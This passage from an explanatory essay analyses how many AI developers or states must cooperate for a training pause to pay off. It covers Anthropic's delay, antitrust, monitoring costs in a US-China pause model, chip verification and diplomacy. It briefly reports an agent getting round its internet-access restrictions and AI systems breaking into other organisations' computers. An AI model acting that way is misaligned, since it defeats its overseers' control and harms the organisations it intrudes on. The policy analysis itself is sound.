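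### Did Anthropic gain by delaying alone?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that such a delay was very substantial when rivals were so close. If he was right about how far the delay would set Anthropic back, and Anthropic still expected to be better off for delaying, then k for a six-week delay would be 1.

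Another explanation is that some of the benefit went to Anthropic itself. A stolen model could help a competitor catch up, so better security protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. If the security is worth more to Anthropic than six weeks of training, the delay wasn't restraint in Schelling's sense, because Anthropic gained from it on balance.

A better reputation may also have made up for part of what Anthropic lost by delaying. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus. Amodei (2026)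 also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that careful practices attract staff, and that competitors become interested in a practice once they hear that recruits chose Anthropic because of it.

In the invented example of the six-week delay, a developer that delays alone gives up 0.015 and gets back 0.0066 from the lower risk. Private benefits worth another 0.0085 would be enough to make k equal 1. You could expect a second developer to follow only if its private benefits were just as large, and a reputation for being the careful company may be worth less once others have it too.

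Outsiders also cannot tell how much training Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day the training starts. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of initial training and would spend the time refining the results, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic also kept releasing products through the autumn. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did delay something, but how much it lost by doing so is unknown.

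In September OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its most capable models, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and at the end of that month it halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that came to light between July and September, in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' computers. A company that stops because it can't control its own model is avoiding an immediate loss to itself. Such a pause is weak evidence of whether the company would stop because of a risk it shares with its rivals, though it means those rivals would lose less by stopping at the same time.

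Tech Trenches reports two further figures that are more informative about k than the six weeks. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. It also asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A developer would make these choices if it could tolerate a short wait alone but would gain from a longer one only if its rivals waited too. So k might be 1 for a two-week wait and greater for a two-month wait. Amodei called an indefinite stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

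### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to slow down resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade in the United States, and anyone who loses money as a result can sue for three times the loss. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

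Legal risk changes the shape of the restraint curve. A developer that pauses on its own takes little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but two or more that agree to pause might face lawsuits. Suppose there are five developers, and each member of a coalition expects to lose 0.08 this way. Members of a coalition of three, who would otherwise gain 0.07 each, now lose. Members of a coalition of four still gain 0.08 each, so k rises from 3 to 4. If the expected loss grows with the coalition's market share, even four developers may not be enough.

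The law also makes it harder to prepare an agreement. To find k, developers would have to compare their training schedules and what they would lose from a delay, information that competitors are wise not to exchange. Even a public offer to pause if others do might look like an invitation to collude. Developers can still copy one another's public commitments without agreeing to do so, as Altman did with evaluators, and US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.

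The legal suspicion is reasonable because a coalition's members may gain by lowering the risk or by weakening competition, and k counts both. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules for pacing would burden new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown that locked in the leader's position could have a low k and still leave everyone else worse off.

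### What a legal mandate changes

If a law requires every developer to pause, nobody has to assemble a coalition or sign an agreement with a competitor. In September, Amodei gave this as a reason for regulation, since it reaches companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. In November, he proposed that the law block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

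In the five-developer example, a mandate that everyone obeyed would give each developer 0.260, compared with 0.070 for each member of a coalition of three. When the other four pause, a developer gains only 0.050 by racing, so an expected penalty slightly above that is enough to make it pause too. A developer that expected all the others to break the law would pause only if the expected penalty were above 0.084. If regulators catch only half of violators, the actual penalties must be twice as large.

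Regulators would still need to check compliance. thezvi suspected that a reluctant company could get round any rules for risk reports, and worried that tests and audits might have no real consequences. A law that developers can satisfy on paper resembles the secret racing described earlier, except that honest developers can no longer respond by resuming work.

The law would also need enough votes in Congress, a number unrelated to k, and Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Once a law was in force, k would no longer matter among the companies it covered. But developers in other countries could carry on, and American companies would lose ground to them throughout the pause.

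## Estimating the number for states

A government considering a pause faces rival governments, but it has powers that a company lacks. It can order every developer on its territory to stop, so that many choices become one, as in the game between two blocs. It can also restrict chip sales and penalise countries that carry on. It has more to lose from a catastrophe than a company does, because its citizens' lives are at stake as well as its companies' profits.

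If American and Chinese developers do nearly all the frontier work, the United States and China may be the only states that matter. Then k would be 1 if either could gain by pausing alone, and 2 if they could gain only by pausing together.

### Two states and four payoffs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that each either pause or race. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

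| | The follower pauses | The follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **The leader races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country that pauses alone gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, while two that pause together get 2.5 each, so k is 2. Racing is each country's dominant strategy, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan chose the inputs for illustration. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two expect to share control equally, unless one races alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Two countries that pause therefore each get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and two that race each get 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

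Of the 1.5 each country gains from a joint pause, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. So k would be 2 even if pausing did not reduce risk, because each country would still save what it would have spent on a contest that neither expected to win outright. The model leaves out other benefits AI might bring, such as faster growth or better medicine. If each country lost more than 1.5 in such benefits by pausing, there would be no k for the two countries.

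### Could the leader gain alone?

The payoff of 0.6 assumes that a country pausing alone ends up with no control at all, which may be too pessimistic for a leader that stops only briefly. Gan also simulated the race month by month, using much higher risks based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The simulated follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from *diffusion*, the knowledge it picks up from the leader, and it has less left to pick up as it gets closer.

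The chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and keeps doing safety research, and to 27% if both pause for that long. A leader that cared mainly about survival could therefore gain by pausing alone, which makes k equal 1 in Hardin's sense, but the pause would use up its whole lead. The follower has no such option, because the leader's own programme carries a 75% risk even without a rival.

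These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop its programme. If both programmes finish instead, the leader pausing alone lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. So whether k is 1 or 2 depends on what the first country to finish could do about the other's programme, and nobody has much evidence about that.

The form of the restraint matters too. A law that capped the leader's monthly risk would lower its own programme's risk from 75% to 65%, but would raise the global risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up at that stage.

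### How long a joint pause could hold

Suppose both countries have paused and the follower secretly restarts. If it restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to overtake the leader, and the leader can respond at any time before then. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in Gan's model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that restarts a year into the pause therefore needs only 8.6 months, although the leader's visible lead hasn't changed.

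Inspectors might find the programme in time. If they make m findings a month on average, they miss it for w months with a probability of e^(−mw). A country that they miss gets 3.2. One that they catch gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. Keeping the agreement pays 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68.

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, so if the time to respond halves, inspectors must find things twice as fast. Each country pays 27m for the inspections.

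| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, each country would do better by racing, which has a payoff of 1.0. Before inspection costs, the two would still gain by pausing together, but the inspections needed to ensure that both comply would cost more than that gain. The cost of restraint includes the cost of holding a coalition together, which here rises until no coalition gains.

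The date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Changed assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never holds |

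The pause was meant to last 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds throughout the period when cheating could succeed. That period ends at month 31.8, after which the follower could no longer catch up before the leader is due to restart.

In the last and most discouraging row, a follower six months behind with equal computing power could overtake in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. How China keeps up therefore matters more than how far behind the United States it is, since a follower that relies on copying has little to copy once the leader stops.

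Gan proposes using the model to test plans such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the two countries would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. On the baseline figures, a five-year pause would become unsustainable in its second year. Stopping the growth in computing power would remove the cause, because the time to catch up would no longer shrink. The agreement would then have to cover chip factories and data centres as well as training.

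In the model, inspections need only remove the expected gain from cheating. This is a lenient standard, because a secret programme still succeeds 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching one would have to give up about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains by pausing.

Greater danger does not always make an agreement easier. In the simulation, a race is so dangerous at first that a leader who discovered cheating would rather stay paused than restart, so it cannot credibly threaten to restart. After about six months of safety research, restarting becomes survivable and the threat becomes credible. If the countries' payoffs use these higher risks, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, and it would need some other support before then.

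### Checking the chips

Inspectors need something to count, and AI chips are easier to count than ideas. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip had been used for or refuse to run a forbidden task.

Rival states would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together or each supply one of two processors that must agree. They would also have to watch the factories. Taking apart one finished device in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

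Aarne and Petrie then asked when a state would keep such an agreement. They set the value of the agreement at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Let W be the value of winning, q the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first side to cheat wins. Cheating doesn't pay if

W × (1 − q) × p < 1.

They assumed that W is at most 1.5 and q at least 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as p is below 0.74, and they thought that quick detection could keep it there. If winning is worth 2 instead, p has to stay below 0.56, unless the chance of catastrophe is about a third, which brings the limit back to 0.75. (If q is above 1 − 1/W, cheating never pays. The paper gives this bound as 1/W, but its own inequality doesn't support that.)

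Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe probably makes the agreement look too stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. A state would presumably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, so it has more reason to risk a race than this assumption implies.

Chips that block forbidden work could be less stable than chips that only report it. A state that got around the block could move ahead while its rivals' chips still blocked them. If the chips only report, everyone can respond at once, but a breakdown would add all the world's restrained computing power to the race at the same time.

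### When one side is far ahead

The same formula gives the value of refusing to sign. Two evenly matched states would each expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.675, from a race, so both would gain from an agreement worth 1 to each. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08, so it would refuse. The follower, which would expect only 0.27, could offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader to a little over 1.08 and still do much better than it would in a race.

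The payment can also go the other way, with a leader sharing technology in return for restraint. For example, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Suppose a pause would lock in the leader's advantage, making the pause worth 1.4 to the leader and only 0.2 to the follower. The follower would do better by racing unless the leader shared technology worth more than 0.07 to the follower.

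Keeping the follower from cheating would take more. If a secret start raised its chance of winning from 20% to 25%, cheating would be worth 0.34, and the technology would have to be worth at least 0.14. The leader gains 0.32 from the pause, so it could provide this and still come out ahead. It should share medicines or access to a finished model, which reward the follower without helping it much to train a rival, rather than research methods, which would help it catch up sooner. The benefits should also arrive year by year, so that a follower that cheats loses the rest.

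### A halt for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It has drafted an international agreement to stop AI from becoming more capable until somebody can show how to proceed safely. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime alliance between rivals, like the one between Churchill's Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States and China would probably lead it, and it might have to last for decades.

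Members would control exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, and would monitor where chips are made, where they go and how they are used. They would offer other countries incentives to comply and threaten enforcement against those that didn't. MIRI doesn't expect deterrence to work on everyone, because some governments or companies may want superintelligence whatever the risk, so it wants members to make building it impossible for themselves and outsiders.

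If a single builder can cause the full harm, restraint by two states achieves nothing once a third can build. The two might still keep everyone else from building by denying them the chips.

This matters even when one outsider can't cause the full harm. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in the United States cause 60% of a harm, those in China 30%, and those elsewhere 10%. Each state would lose 100 from the whole harm, and each of the two large states would give up 65 by pausing. The United States would have a net loss of 5 if it paused alone. If both pause, each has a net gain of 25, so k is 2.

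But companies elsewhere could hire the researchers and serve the customers that the members had given up. If these companies took over more than 28% of the halted activity, both members would lose by pausing. The share they would take over is one of the most important things for a government to know when deciding whether to join, and it depends mainly on how many chips they can get.

Better algorithms make chip controls less effective. Suppose a dangerous system takes a million chips today, and the number needed halves every year. A country with 50,000 chips could build one in a little over four years without buying any more. Aarne and Petrie concede that algorithmic progress could eventually make even small computations dangerous, and that older chips without the extra processor would remain hard to control. MIRI's plan would therefore restrict research as well as training. Restricting research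 might slow the decline in the number of chips needed, but forbidden experiments are much easier to hide than data centres.

States without frontier developers remove almost none of the harm by pausing, so pausing alone never puts them in a smallest viable set. They contribute by reducing leakage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for producing them, and any country with spare electricity can host a data centre. Two large states might be enough, making k equal to 2, but only if countries like these cooperate.

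Some of them also want to bring the larger states together. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person involved described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", but Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval.

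### Penalties and shared benefits

Members can make joining more attractive by rewarding members or penalising outsiders, but the two affect k differently. Suppose there are five equal states. A state that restrains itself loses 10, and its restraint gives 4 to every state, including itself. In the third column, members also share something worth 3 to each of them, such as access to one another's safety research. In the last column, each member restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers every outsider's payoff by 3.5.

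| Members | Each member | Each member, with shared benefits | Each outsider | Each outsider, with trade penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | +2 | +5 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 4 | +6 | +9 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | +10 | +13 | n/a | n/a |

Shared benefits lower k from 3 to 2. They don't stop free riding, since either member would get 4 by leaving the coalition if the other kept up its restraint.

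The penalties leave k at 3 because they don't change the baseline, but they do change states' incentives to stay in or join the coalition. Without penalties, a member of a coalition of three gets 2 by staying and 8 by leaving. With them, it gets only 1 by leaving, so it stays. An outsider would get 6 by joining the three and 1.5 by staying out, so the other two states join as well.

This assumes that imposing penalties doesn't reduce the members' payoffs. If restricting trade reduced each member's payoff by 1.5 per outsider, each state in a coalition of three would lose 1 overall, and k would rise to 4. Penalties lower k when they prevent leakage, in which outsiders expand in response to others' restraint. If each outsider's expansion reduced every other state's payoff by 1.5, k would be 4, and a penalty that stopped the expansion without reducing members' payoffs would bring it back to 3.

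Chip controls can lengthen the time the follower needs to catch up without requiring anybody to race again. In Gan's simulation, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to nearly 15. But chip controls can also make an agreement less attractive to the follower. If the leader expects 55% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from cheating, and the last month in which the pause can hold comes earlier, at 10.8 instead of 18.9.

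The United States already restricts China's supply of advanced chips, though it does so to keep its lead rather than to enforce a pause. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the threat of tighter controls still gives the United States leverage, but that leverage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips.

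### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the end of the visit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

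Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that to set up a warning channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely. China objected to the rules. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*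 (2026) reported that he gave no details or dates. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a separate session in November.

Bessent announced one specific understanding, that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. This could be real restraint, because waiting for a human may slow a commander down. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Gan's model would predict trouble for such a promise, since a country could break it with little fear of discovery.

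None of these measures would slow the development of AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
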